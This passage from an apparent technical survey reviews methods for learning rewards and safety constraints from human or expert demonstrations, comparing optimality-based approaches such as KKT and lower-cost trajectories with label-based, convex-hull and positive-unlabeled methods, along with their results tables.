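Some explanations of a person's behavior π need only a program for π and a line or two more. No explanation can be much shorter, since every one has to reproduce π. A sensible account is longer because it also has to state how strong each of her biases is, for example why an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for chocolate more than what she would pay for wine. And if the sensible account is (p, R), where R is what she wants and p is how she acts on it, then (−p, −R) is about the same length. In that account, she wants the opposite of everything and consistently fails to get it.

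The claims about the short explanations are theorems, given a reasonable programming language. The claim that the sensible account is much longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence of how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. The paper concludes that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how well they pursue it that observation can't supply. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

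In the corridor, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer, because "she goes up to the wall" is a shorter description than "she stops half a metre before the wall".

### How much of the argument survives when the cost is known

The core of the argument still applies when the cost is known, except that the learner has to separate the planner from the constraint instead of from the reward. A demonstrator who takes the long way round may be doing so out of habit, with no constraint at all, or she may be a perfect optimiser and the constraint forbids every lower-cost route. Any explanation in between also fits, and perfect knowledge of her policy wouldn't show which one is right.

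But the learner usually also assumes that the demonstrator obeys the rules. Every state she visits is then safe, however she plans, so her behaviour rules out many constraints, even though it couldn't rule out any reward function. The learner also takes as given that she prefers low costs and doesn't set out to break rules, which rules out the explanation with everything reversed.

Being wrong also has milder consequences when the cost function is known and the demonstrator obeys the rules. A robot that repeats her path on the same task breaks no rule, and it knows the path's cost in advance. For an unknown reward, Armstrong and Mindermann use Tom Everitt and colleagues' result that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that fits the data makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Even copying the person doesn't protect against this, because she may be failing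 badly by her own standards.

It is less clear how far the argument about complexity applies here. Human judgement has many interacting biases, but someone steering a trolley may deviate from the optimum in a simple way, such as always leaving the same margin. The learner could then measure that margin from one visible wall. It would still have to assume that the demonstrator treats visible and invisible walls alike, which is itself a small normative assumption.

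### How small errors in the model mislead the learner

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a learner that has no information about the planner. In practice, a learner assumes a specific planner, which may differ from the true one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how close the two must be when the aim is to learn a reward.

Assuming exact optimality leaves no room for error. The Boltzmann model, a form of soft optimality, allows far more. It recovers a reward with the right optimal behaviour as long as the demonstrator takes the best actions more often than any others in every state. That covers many clumsy demonstrators, but not one who habitually takes the second-best action. If the learner's only mistake is a wrong value of β, it even ranks all policies correctly.

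The same paper shows that none of the standard models is robust to an error in the dynamics or in the *discount rate*, the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even small errors of this kind are not guaranteed to lead to similar behaviour. Skalse and Abate had presumed in the earlier paper that they would.

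The distance between two rewards ranges from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Any error in the dynamics or the discount rate, however small, can put the learned reward at least 0.5 from the true one. A small error in the observed behaviour can push the distance arbitrarily close to 1.

In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who gets 0.01 more reward from route A than from route B takes A 50.25% of the time. If she got 0.01 more from B, she would take A 49.75% of the time. Misjudging how often she takes A by half a percentage point is enough to reverse the conclusion about which route she prefers.

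These are worst cases, and the theorems don't estimate how often they occur. Skalse and Abate point out that some of them may disappear if the learner knows more about the reward beforehand. For example, if only one step in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount rate does no harm, because it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

Their reassuring result about β doesn't carry over to constraints. In reward learning, doubling β has the same effect as doubling the reward, and the scale of a reward doesn't affect which behaviour is best. When the cost is known, its scale is fixed, so a wrong β changes the conclusions. In the three-route example, a wrong β raised the learner's belief that the lowest-cost route was closed from 3% to 99%. The error fades with more data if the demonstrator chooses at random. Someone who ignores cost completely has a 30% chance of avoiding an open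 route throughout three trips, but less than a 2% chance of avoiding it throughout ten, and a single trip along the route shows that it is open.

The discouraging results apply only partly here. Suppose one route brings a reward of 10 after two steps and another brings 12 after five. With a discount factor of 0.95, the longer route is worth more (9.29 against 9.03). With 0.94, the shorter one is worth more (8.84 against 8.81). If the true factor is 0.95 but the learner assumes 0.94, it wrongly infers from the demonstrator's choice of the longer route that the shorter one is closed.

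However, such a small error matters only when trajectories nearly tie in cost, and the margin δ can keep it from producing false rules. Suppose the assumed cost of every trajectory is within 5% of its true cost. A permitted trajectory truly costs at least as much as an optimal demonstration, so its assumed cost is at least 0.95/1.05, or about 90.5%, of the demonstration's. If the learner ignores savings of less than 9.5%, it will never infer a false rule because of this error, but it will miss rules with a smaller effect on cost. A method without a margin lacks this protection, as Chaubey and colleagues found with slightly wrong cost weights.

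### Modelling what the demonstrator could see

If we know how the demonstrator falls short of optimal, we can include that in the learner's model of the demonstrator. Ignorance is a good candidate for modeling, because geometry determines what a person can see from a given place.

Suppose a woman is looking for the kitchen in an unfamiliar house. She walks 4 metres down the left passage, finds it blocked, comes back and takes the right one. A learner that assumes she knew the house can't explain her path. The same path without the 8-metre detour is shorter, so the learner must infer that it is unsafe, yet she visited every point on it. This contradiction at least shows that the assumption is false. If she instead walks past a short cut because it is hidden behind a cupboard, there is no contradiction, and the learner wrongly certifies the short cut as blocked.

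*Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the demonstrator can see in every direction but not through obstacles, and that she remembers what she has seen. She always takes the shortest path around the obstacles she knows about, and replans as she sees more. Under this model the excursion becomes useful evidence, because going left shows that the left passage looked open and shorter, and coming back shows that something she couldn't see at first was in the way.

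The learner uses the model to judge whether a new path is safe:

1. Assume that the new path is free of obstacles.
2. Look for a layout of obstacles that leaves it free and also explains the demonstration. At each turn, the plan she seems to have been following must be no longer than any alternative, given what she had seen by then.
3. If there is such a layout, call the path possibly safe. If the learner can prove that there isn't one, call it certainly unsafe. Otherwise, leave it undecided.

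In a simulated house, Knuth and colleagues tested 100 new paths against one demonstration and repeated this 50 times. On average, the method classified 64 paths as certainly unsafe, 22 as undecided, and about 14 as possibly safe. Roughly five of those 14 were safe in the actual layout. A one-in-three success rate would be unacceptable for a car, but narrowing 100 paths down to 14 is useful for their robot, which has no momentum and can turn back if it finds the way blocked.

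The method assumes that obstacles consist of thin, straight pieces and that each piece touches a point where the demonstrator turned, which rules out an obstacle standing on its own in the middle of a room. It also assumes that the learner knows where the demonstrator gathered her information. A version that would eventually find a suitable layout whenever one exists is too slow to run, so the experiments use a faster version that can miss some layouts. Checking one path took about two seconds, but the search for a map from a scouting robot's successive demonstrations ran for ten hours.

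### Noticing a poor fit

Nobody can model every weakness in advance, so it helps to know when the assumed model fits badly. An obvious check is the KKT residual, the amount by which the optimality equations fail to balance. As with the valve, the residual is above zero if the woman stops at a different place each evening and zero if she always stops at 9.5 metres.

A large residual is therefore a good sign of clumsiness, but it doesn't reveal consistent caution. This limits its usefulness, because the errors caused by clumsiness shrink with more data anyway. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) infers constraints with straight edges by minimising a KKT residual and reports that the method tolerates noisy observations and suboptimal demonstrations, which is plausible if the errors vary. A suspiciously large unsafe set isn't a reliable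 sign of suboptimality either, because Qadri and colleagues showed that optimal demonstrations can also produce one if the demonstrator's machine is slow to brake or turn.

The learner can sometimes estimate β from the same recordings. Suppose that in 100 trips a demonstrator takes the route with cost 2 on 88 trips and the route with cost 3 on 12. Under soft optimality the first route is e^β times as likely as the second, so β is about ln(88/12), or 2. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the cheapest route is open. If it were open, she would take it on about 87% of her trips, so its absence from all 100 is strong evidence that it is closed. The estimate requires her to use at least two routes with different costs, and the learner still can't tell a closed route from one she doesn't know about.

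The recordings used to learn the rules can't also determine the margin δ, so many methods take it as given. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), for instance, assumes that every demonstration is within a factor δ of optimal and that the reward is known. One way to estimate δ is to record the demonstrator somewhere with no unknown rules. If the shortest permitted path there is 10 metres and she walks 10.8, then δ is at least 8%. It could be higher, since she may do worse on another day.

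### Combining different demonstrators

Recordings from several people help when their faults differ. Suppose three people stop 50, 20 and 5 centimetres before the wall. The learner can locate the wall to within 5 centimetres, provided all three people obey the rule and the learner doesn't treat every stop as the exact limit.

A learner can do better if it is given a rough estimate of how good each demonstrator is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), each demonstrator comes with a declared level of suboptimality, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is at least as good as declared. The paper gives two bounds on the remaining error. One requires some mixture of the demonstrators to be close to optimal, and the other requires only that their demonstrations together cover enough of the possibilities.

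The same approach would work for the wall. Suppose three people stop at different places, and each has a declared limit on how far short of the wall they stop.

| Person | Stops at | Declared to be within | So the wall is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 m | 1 m | 9.5 and 10.5 m |
| B | 9.9 m | 0.3 m | 9.9 and 10.2 m |
| C | 8.8 m | 1.3 m | 8.8 and 10.1 m |

The wall has to be in all three ranges, so it is between 9.9 and 10.1 metres. C is the least accurate of the three but sets the upper end of this interval, because C's error is almost as large as its declared limit. The 2026 paper describes a similar effect, in which a demonstrator close to the declared limit rules out additional rewards. If C's declared limit had been 1 metre, C's range would have ended at 9.8 metres and no distance would have been in all three ranges. The learner could then infer that at least one declared limit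 was wrong, but not which one.

Someone has to supply these declarations, and people may find it easier to rank demonstrations than to say how far each falls short. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked, without needing a comparison of every pair. It reports more accurate constraints than earlier methods, including for violations of different severity. The ranking gives the learner information about the demonstrators that it couldn't get from their behaviour alone. But to learn how severe different violations are, the method needs recordings of people breaking the rules, which the optimality assumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

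## Learning from data with no optimality assumption, and how the two compare

Recordings of people breaking the rules can show what is forbidden even if nobody in them acted efficiently. A learner that doesn't assume optimality can't conclude anything from a detour, so it needs another basis for choosing between rules, and that basis determines which mistakes it tends to make.

### Labels on violations

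In the corridor where the rule was "visit A, then B", the learner could rule out "visit both, in any order" only because one walker started near B and went to A first. With labels, the learner can rule it out more directly if someone visits B and then A and a supervisor marks the walk as wrong, no matter where the walk started or how roundabout it was.

A labelled violation, like an inferred unsafe trajectory, breaks the rule somewhere, so the integer programs from earlier sections could use both. Labels can also reveal rules that never affect the demonstrator's route, such as the rule against going near the open shaft in the cellar, because a supervisor can mark a path near the shaft as wrong even if no errand leads there.

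The drawback is that somebody has to produce the violations. Suppose a learner knows only that the limit on a valve is between 0 and 10. If it repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range and gets feedback on whether the setting was acceptable, ten tests narrow the limit to a range of about 0.01, but about half the tests will break the rule. A single demonstration by someone who wanted to open the valve further would give the exact limit with no violations.

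For rules about order, the usual method searches for the smallest temporal logic formula that every acceptable trace satisfies and every unacceptable one breaks. A *trace* is a record of which propositions are true at each moment. As in Chou and colleagues' search, a solver builds the formula from yes-or-no variables, but this method doesn't need a cost function or a model of how the system moves.

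Sensors make mistakes, though, and one wrong reading can make an acceptable trace look like a violation. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for this by considering every version of a trace that differs from the recording in at most k entries. The formula has to match the trace's label on at least one of these versions. A trace with five moments and three propositions has 15 entries, so there are 16 versions if the learner allows at most one error and 1,941 if it allows up to four. The learner may also leave a set share of the traces unexplained.

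Fahim and colleagues tested this on an air-conditioning system. The true rule was that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next moment. With four kinds of sensor error, the method learned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied" three times and a more complicated formula once. They acknowledge that the first formula reverses the direction of the true rule. It also leaves out the temperature, and a controller could obey it by never switching the air conditioning on.

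In six further tests, they count the method as recovering part of the true formula in five. For instance, when the true rule was that a proposition is never true, the method learned only that it is false at the start. This may be partly because the tests allowed 14% to 25% of the traces to go unexplained. Since the search favors small formulas, a small formula that fits most of the traces can then be chosen over the true one. They also compared the method with an older one that assumes the recordings are correct, which usually did worse. They judged this by reading the formulas and plan to develop a numerical measure.

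### Why permitted examples are not enough

Preferring small formulas works only because the violations rule out formulas that are too weak. If the data contains only acceptable traces, the smallest formula that fits is one that allows every possible trace, no matter how many traces the data contains. A theorem E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 shows how general this problem is.

Gold's learner receives an endless series of permitted examples, in which every permitted behaviour appears sooner or later. It guesses a rule after each example and succeeds if it eventually reaches the right rule and never changes its guess again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every rule in a class that contains all the finite sets of behaviours and at least one infinite set.

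A simpler class of rules shows why. Suppose a night guard walks at least one round of a yard every night, and the rule either limits the number of rounds or sets no limit.

1. Show the learner nights with one round until it guesses "at most one". It has to do so eventually, because that may be the rule.
2. Show it nights with two rounds until it guesses "at most two".
3. Continue with three, four and so on.

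This series eventually contains every number of rounds, so it is a valid series of examples for a yard with no maximum. But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on "no maximum". A learner that starts by guessing "no maximum" fails when the yard does have a maximum, because no permitted example can prove the guess wrong.

One labelled violation rules out "no maximum". Gold showed that when examples are labelled as satisfying or violating the rule, a learner can succeed for any class of rules that a program can list and check. The learner goes through the list and keeps the first rule that fits the examples so far. Every wrong rule conflicts with some labelled example, so the learner eventually moves past it.

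The theorem doesn't apply to every class. If the learner knows that a maximum exists, it can guess the largest number of rounds it has seen, and it will be right from the first night the guard reaches the maximum. Assuming that the unsafe set is a box or limiting the length of a formula has a similar effect. Assuming optimality avoids the problem by making the guard's choice depend on the limit. If she earns money for every round and always walks as many as the rule allows, a single night reveals the maximum.

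### Preferring rules that are hard to satisfy by chance

A learner that sees only acceptable examples therefore has to prefer strict rules to weak ones. The tightly fitted formulas that Chou and colleagues used for comparison are one way to do this. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses probabilities instead.

Their formulas all follow one template, which joins three kinds of clause with "and":

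- something is true throughout, such as the robot not touching anything;
- a subtask eventually gets done;
- one subtask comes before another.

The learner knows the possible subtasks and has to find out which clauses belong in the rule. It defines its prior over formulas with a small random program that picks clauses and orders subtasks. The likelihood treats each clause as a fair coin toss. A formula with n clauses has 2^n possible outcomes, and every clause is true in only one of them, so a demonstration that satisfies the formula gives it a weight of 2^n. A demonstration that breaks the formula gives it a very small weight ε.

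Suppose a demonstrator sets a table by putting down the plate, then the fork, then the knife. The strictest ordering has three clauses (plate before fork, plate before knife, fork before knife), so it gets a weight of 8. "The plate comes first" has two clauses and gets 4, and "any order" gets 1. If she next puts down the plate, then the knife, then the fork, the weight of the strictest ordering drops to 8ε, while that of "the plate comes first" rises to 16. The learner infers that the fork and knife can go in either order because she varied it.

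If she had put the fork down before the knife ten times in a row, the odds of the strictest ordering over "the plate comes first" would have risen by a factor of 1,024. But the order might just be her habit. An optimality-based learner wouldn't infer a rule from it, because swapping the fork and knife saves nothing. For the same reason, that learner would miss a real rule about their order.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a similar likelihood but calculate how often random actions would satisfy each rule. Counting clauses is faster and needs no model of the environment, but it gives equal weight to clauses that almost anyone would satisfy and clauses that are hard to satisfy by accident. Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the learned and true specifications, both in an artificial environment and in the task of setting a real dinner table. Their method can also use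 labelled violations, and it returns a probability for each formula.

### Staying within the demonstrated range

A learner can also allow only what the demonstrations show to be safe, without trying to work out where the limit is. The crudest version allows only the demonstrated behaviour, but *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner et al.) shows how to allow more behaviour safely.

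Their method applies to caps on averages, like the household's fuel limit. Suppose one delivery driver averages 2 units of fuel and 6 minutes of noise per trip, and another averages 5 units and 1 minute. The learner is given trips from both drivers and the fact that both obey the caps on fuel and noise, but not the caps themselves. If it tosses a coin before each trip to decide which driver to imitate, it will average 3.5 units and 3.5 minutes, which must be within the caps because both drivers' averages are.

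The same is true of any other mixture of any number of drivers. The set of all these mixtures is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, and the learner treats everything outside it as forbidden. Liu and colleagues explain that this works because the average constraint cost is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action.

Mixing here means alternating between whole trips, not averaging locations. Alternating between two routes that avoid a pit never leads into it, even though the point halfway between two safe points on opposite sides of the pit is in the middle of it.

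The learner doesn't need to know what the drivers wanted or whether they were good at getting it. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes the method as having safety guarantees and carrying over to new tasks. But the method is very cautious. With only these two drivers, the learner would even reject a policy that averages 1 unit and 1 minute, because no mixture of the two gives those numbers. Demonstrators who go right up to different caps would enlarge the hull, so optimal demonstrations still help, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them.

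Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, SafeQIL, has a softer boundary. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state s comes from the demonstrations. The agent receives the ordinary task reward in familiar states and a penalty of log φ(s) in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is −2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and −4.6 for 0.01. The method also limits the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state, based on the value of an action the demonstrator took in a related state. As a result, a large reward beyond an unfamiliar area attracts the agent less, and the agent has a reason to return to familiar states after straying.

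People using a keyboard gave 40 demonstrations per task and never broke a rule. In the table, "violations" is the average safety cost per run, and the unconstrained agent is trained only for reward.

| Task | Reward, people | Reward, SafeQIL | Violations, unconstrained agent | Violations, SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 11.4 | 5.3 | 49.2 | 34.2 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 | 27.1 | 392.2 | 29.3 |
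| Press buttons | 14.1 | −3.8 | 299.3 | 70.1 |
| Push an object | 7.5 | −0.6 | 245.4 | 57.2 |

SafeQIL reduced violations by 30% to 92%, and it had fewer than Malik and colleagues' constraint network on all four tasks. But it performed far worse than the people it learned from, and on the last two tasks it earned a negative reward. A Bayesian method related to Malik and colleagues' had fewer violations than SafeQIL on three tasks, though its reward was much lower on two of them. The results come from three training runs per task, and on the button task the number of violations varied between runs by about as much as its average.

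SafeQIL also has to be trained in the environment, where it can break rules while it learns, and it never produces a rule that someone could read or give to another robot. It also isn't entirely free of the optimality assumption, because Papadopoulos and Vouros's proof that unfamiliar actions have lower values assumes that no policy does better than the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visited.

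### Deciding which state is to blame

*Positive-unlabeled learning* uses data in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest may be positive or negative. Demonstrated states are the positive examples because they are all safe, while states in a trajectory that scores better than the demonstration are unlabeled because they may be safe or unsafe. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) uses this idea to learn constraints.

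Their method still relies on optimality, since it assumes that the expert maximises a known reward. It trains a policy, keeps only the trajectories that earn about as much reward as the expert's or more, and assumes that these broke the unknown rule. The positive-unlabeled step then identifies which states in those trajectories broke it.

Suppose the expert and the learner's policy both go through the same safe doorway, and 40 of the 100 recorded visits are the expert's. A classifier trained to recognise the expert's visits gives the doorway a score of 0.4. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the learner marks the doorway as unsafe. But if the expert accounts for 40% of the visits to every safe place, safe places all score 0.4 and unsafe ones score 0, so a threshold of 0.2 separates them.

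The weak point is the assumption that the proportion is the same everywhere. If the policy often cuts a safe corner that the expert rarely uses, that corner may score 0.1 and be forbidden. Nobody knows the right proportion in advance, so Peng and Billard set the threshold to 0.2 or 0.3 by tuning it for each task.

They also noticed that once the network has learned to forbid an area, the policy stops going there, so later rounds contain no data from it and the network can forget the prohibition. Their method therefore stores the states that seem most likely to be unsafe and reuses them in later rounds. It learned more accurate constraints than Malik and colleagues' method in two simulated tasks, one between two straight walls and the other with an irregular obstacle. In a third task with a single straight wall, the difference was small.

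Peng and Billard also reran one of Malik and colleagues' experiments, in which a plain classifier had done much worse than the constraint network. They found that the classifier had learned constraints as accurate as the network's. The classifier gives a score of 0.5 to states that both the expert and the policy visit, and the training procedure counted each of these as a partial violation, so the penalty kept growing and worsened the policy's performance. When they counted only states that scored below 0.2 as violations, the classifier's policy eventually earned as much reward as the network's. A policy's behaviour can therefore be a poor measure of the constraint it learned from.

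### Adding stored data of unknown quality

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually requires trying out new policies, which may be dangerous on a real machine. ICSDICE, which Quan, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only stored data, with one set of recordings from an expert and another from policies that may have broken the rules. It is a mixed case because it assumes that the expert is optimal but does not assume this of the other policies.

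ICSDICE looks for a weighting of the stored data that earns more on average than the expert does. Suppose the expert earns 8 per trip. In the second set, trips through a certain gate earn 10 and the others earn 6. Any weighting that averages more than 8 must put more than half its weight on trips through the gate. The expert never used the gate, so the learner infers that it is forbidden.

This is the argument from better trajectories again, except that the trajectories come from recordings instead of a planner. The learner doesn't need a model of the dynamics, because somebody has driven through the gate. But if nobody in the second set did, the learner has no evidence about the gate. The data therefore have to include violations for the method to find the rule, though the violations don't need labels.

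### Inventing the violations with a learned model

Zhang, Chou and Chiu try to do without the second set in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, an October 2026 preprint. Their method fits a dynamics model to the recordings of the expert and uses it to predict what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

The first tests of the learned dynamics used rules whose shape was known, so the learner had to find only one number. It received a single expert trajectory for each simulated robot, and a mixed-integer program chose the number for which that trajectory came closest to satisfying the KKT conditions. The number was the squared radius of a forbidden sphere for the first two robots and the position of a wall behind the robot for the other two.

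| Robot | True value | Learned value | Error | ICSDICE's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 | 0.0084 | – |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 | 0 | – |
| HalfCheetah | −3 | −2.98 | 0.02 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | −3 | −2.05 | 0.95 | −3.99 |

The swimmer's error, though small in absolute terms, is 21% of the true value and makes the sphere's radius 10% too large. On BlockedAnt, a four-legged robot, the KKT method placed the wall almost one unit too close, which is cautious, while ICSDICE placed it almost one unit too far away, which would let the robot walk through the real one.

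Zhang, Chou and Chiu point out that BlockedAnt's demonstration satisfied the KKT conditions less well than the other demonstrations did. The program keeps every place the demonstrator went on the allowed side of the wall, so the robot must have stayed at −2.05 or further forward throughout. The learner then made the same mistake as it did with the trolley that always stopped short of the wall.

They also prove that, under regularity conditions, a small enough error in the learned dynamics causes only a proportionally small error in the learned number. The result doesn't limit the effect of a large error.

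### Why a better score implies a violation

If the shape is unknown, a neural network has to represent the constraint, and the method becomes *Counterfactual KKT*. The KKT part of the training penalises the network when the expert's behaviour doesn't fit the conditions. Since this uses only the expert's states, which are all safe, the method also needs examples of unsafe ones. It creates them as follows:

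1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Change the controls at random in 64 different ways, and use the learned dynamics to predict where each version leads.
3. Score each version by the reward it earns in those steps plus an estimate of what the robot could still earn afterwards.
4. Keep the versions that score higher than the expert's own controls, and train the network to rate them as unsafe on average.

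The third step matters because a robot can earn more now but end up somewhere worse. Suppose the expert earns 4 in the 24 steps and 6 afterwards, for a total of 10. One altered version earns 7, but the best permitted continuation then earns only 2. Its total of 9 is lower than the expert's, so we learn nothing from it. Another earns 5 and can still earn 6 afterwards, for a total of 11, which is higher than the expert's.

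The paper's lemma implies that the second version must break the rule somewhere in the 24 steps. If it didn't, the expert could have followed it, taken the best permitted continuation, and earned 11. An optimal expert would have done that instead of earning 10. Chou and colleagues used the same argument in 2018, but their altered segments had to rejoin the demonstration. Including the value of the final state removes that requirement.

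The lemma assumes a globally optimal expert, exact dynamics and the exact value of the final state. Zhang, Chou and Chiu don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice. If the estimate for the first version's final state were 4 instead of 2, its total would be 11, and the learner would wrongly treat it as a violation. The value estimate and the dynamics model both come only from the expert's recordings, so they are least reliable in the states the altered controls lead to. The changes to the controls were large in the robot tests. If the expert's control is 0, the random change pushes it to one of its limits about 62% of the time.

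To check the selection, they compared the kept versions with the true rules of five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of these versions contained at least one forbidden state. This is encouraging, but they checked states that the model predicted, so the result doesn't show whether a real robot would have reached them. Many random versions might also have broken the rules. Comparing the kept versions with the rejected ones would have shown how much the scoring contributes.

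### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

The learner had about 30,000 recorded expert steps in each of four simulated mazes. ICSDICE also received 7,000 steps that might contain violations. Overlap is measured as in Chaubey and colleagues' tests, where 1 is a perfect match. The violation columns give the share of moments at which a robot planning with the learned map broke the true rule.

| Maze | Overlap, ICSDICE | Overlap, Counterfactual KKT | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT |
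|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.28 | 0.59 | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.72 | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0.43 | 0.82 | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 0.40 | 0.70 | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.707 | 18.1% | 7.5% |

The controller caused some of the remaining violations by cutting corners. Even with the true map, the robot broke the rule up to 6% of the time. For every method, Zhang, Chou and Chiu marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as unsafe. The overlap figures therefore test whether a method ranks places correctly, but not whether it can find the right cutoff between safe and unsafe.

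The hardest tests used five simulated robots with 11 to 27 state variables. Counterfactual KKT learned its constraints from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE and the other methods also received 200,000 lower-quality steps. Violations are the average number of forbidden steps in a 1,000-step run. The last column is the probability that Counterfactual KKT's network scores a random forbidden state as more dangerous than a random permitted one. Guessing would give 0.5.

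| Robot and rule | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT | Reduction | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% | 0.83 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% | 0.62 |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% | 0.60 |
| HalfCheetah, wall behind it | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% | 0.99 |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% | 0.71 |

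The learned constraint ranked states almost perfectly for HalfCheetah, where violations fell the least, but only slightly better than guessing for the second ant and the hopper, where violations fell by more than 80%. This supports Peng and Billard's warning about judging constraints by a policy's behaviour. The HalfCheetah result also varied so much across the ten training runs that the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

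Both parts of the method contributed. With only the invented violations, the network ranked states slightly better on average but rejected every step in the lower-quality data, including the safe ones. With only the KKT part, it ranked states much worse and permitted too much for four of the five robots. The complete method permitted somewhat less than the true rule for all five.

These results are promising, but they come from the people who designed the method, and other groups haven't had time to repeat them. All the tests were simulations. The constraints were learned from safe data alone, but the final policies, whose behaviour the table reports, were also trained on the lower-quality data after Counterfactual KKT had filtered out the steps it classified as unsafe.

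The method also requires a known reward. When Zhang, Chou and Chiu replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict its values, violations rose for all five robots, and for the second ant and HalfCheetah they were higher than with ICSDICE. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well reduced violations again, but this requires knowing the true reward.

### Comparing the approaches

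The comparison between Counterfactual KKT and ICSDICE can't show how well a learner does without the optimality assumption, because both methods use expert data and infer prohibitions from the options the expert didn't take. A direct test would teach the same rule to some learners with optimal demonstrations and to others with labelled or suboptimal ones. Of the experiments described so far, only the toy problem with tightly fitted formulas comes close to this.

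A learner can also use the two kinds of data together. Suppose an expert who wants to open the valve to 3 always stops at 2, and the learner infers a limit of 2. If an apprentice later opens it to 2.3 and a supervisor confirms that this was safe, the limit must be at least 2.3, and the expert was only being careful. The expert's recordings alone could not have shown this. A few safe recordings from non-experts can therefore expose a false optimality assumption without anyone having to break a rule.

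The table compares what each approach needs and how it usually fails. The example counts and computing times come from different problems, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Approach | Examples | Labels | Knowledge of cost and dynamics | Computation | Guarantee | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-cost trajectories (Chou and colleagues) | 1 to 15 globally optimal demonstrations | none | cost, and dynamics or a simulator | minutes to hours | certified sets are correct if the premises hold | turns inefficiency into a rule |
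| KKT conditions (Chou and colleagues) | 2 to 6 locally optimal demonstrations | none | cost up to unknown weights, and formulas for the dynamics | often under a minute | as above, for exact local optima | turns consistent caution into a rule |
| Constraint network (Malik and colleagues) | expert demonstrations, plus the learner's own trials | none | reward and a simulator | repeated policy training | none for the learned network | forbids places that nobody had a reason to visit |
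| Labelled traces (Fahim and colleagues) | acceptable and unacceptable traces | required | neither | up to 73 seconds for small formulas | smallest formula within the error tolerance | formula is too simple |
| Weighted templates (Shah and colleagues) | acceptable traces | optional | neither | random sampling of formulas | none, but gives probabilities | turns habits into rules |
| Convex hull (Lindner and colleagues) | safe demonstrations with varied aims | none | demonstrators' rewards not needed | linear programming | safe even if demonstrators are clumsy | too cautious |
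| SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros) | 40 demonstrations, plus practice | none | observed rewards and an environment to practise in | training one policy | none for the trained agent | fails the task or still breaks rules |
| Positive-unlabeled learning (Peng and Billard) | 6 to 45 demonstrations, plus simulated trials | none | reward and a simulator | repeated policy training | none for the learned network | forbids safe places the expert seldom uses |
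| ICSDICE (Quan and colleagues) | expert data and data that may contain violations | none | recorded rewards | training on stored data | none where the stored data have gaps | misses rules that nobody in the data broke |
| Counterfactual KKT (Zhang, Chou and Chiu) | 1 expert trajectory if the shape is known, otherwise about 50 | none | reward; learns the dynamics | 5 to 10 minutes per training run | lemma holds only for exact models and an optimal expert | mistakes model errors for violations |
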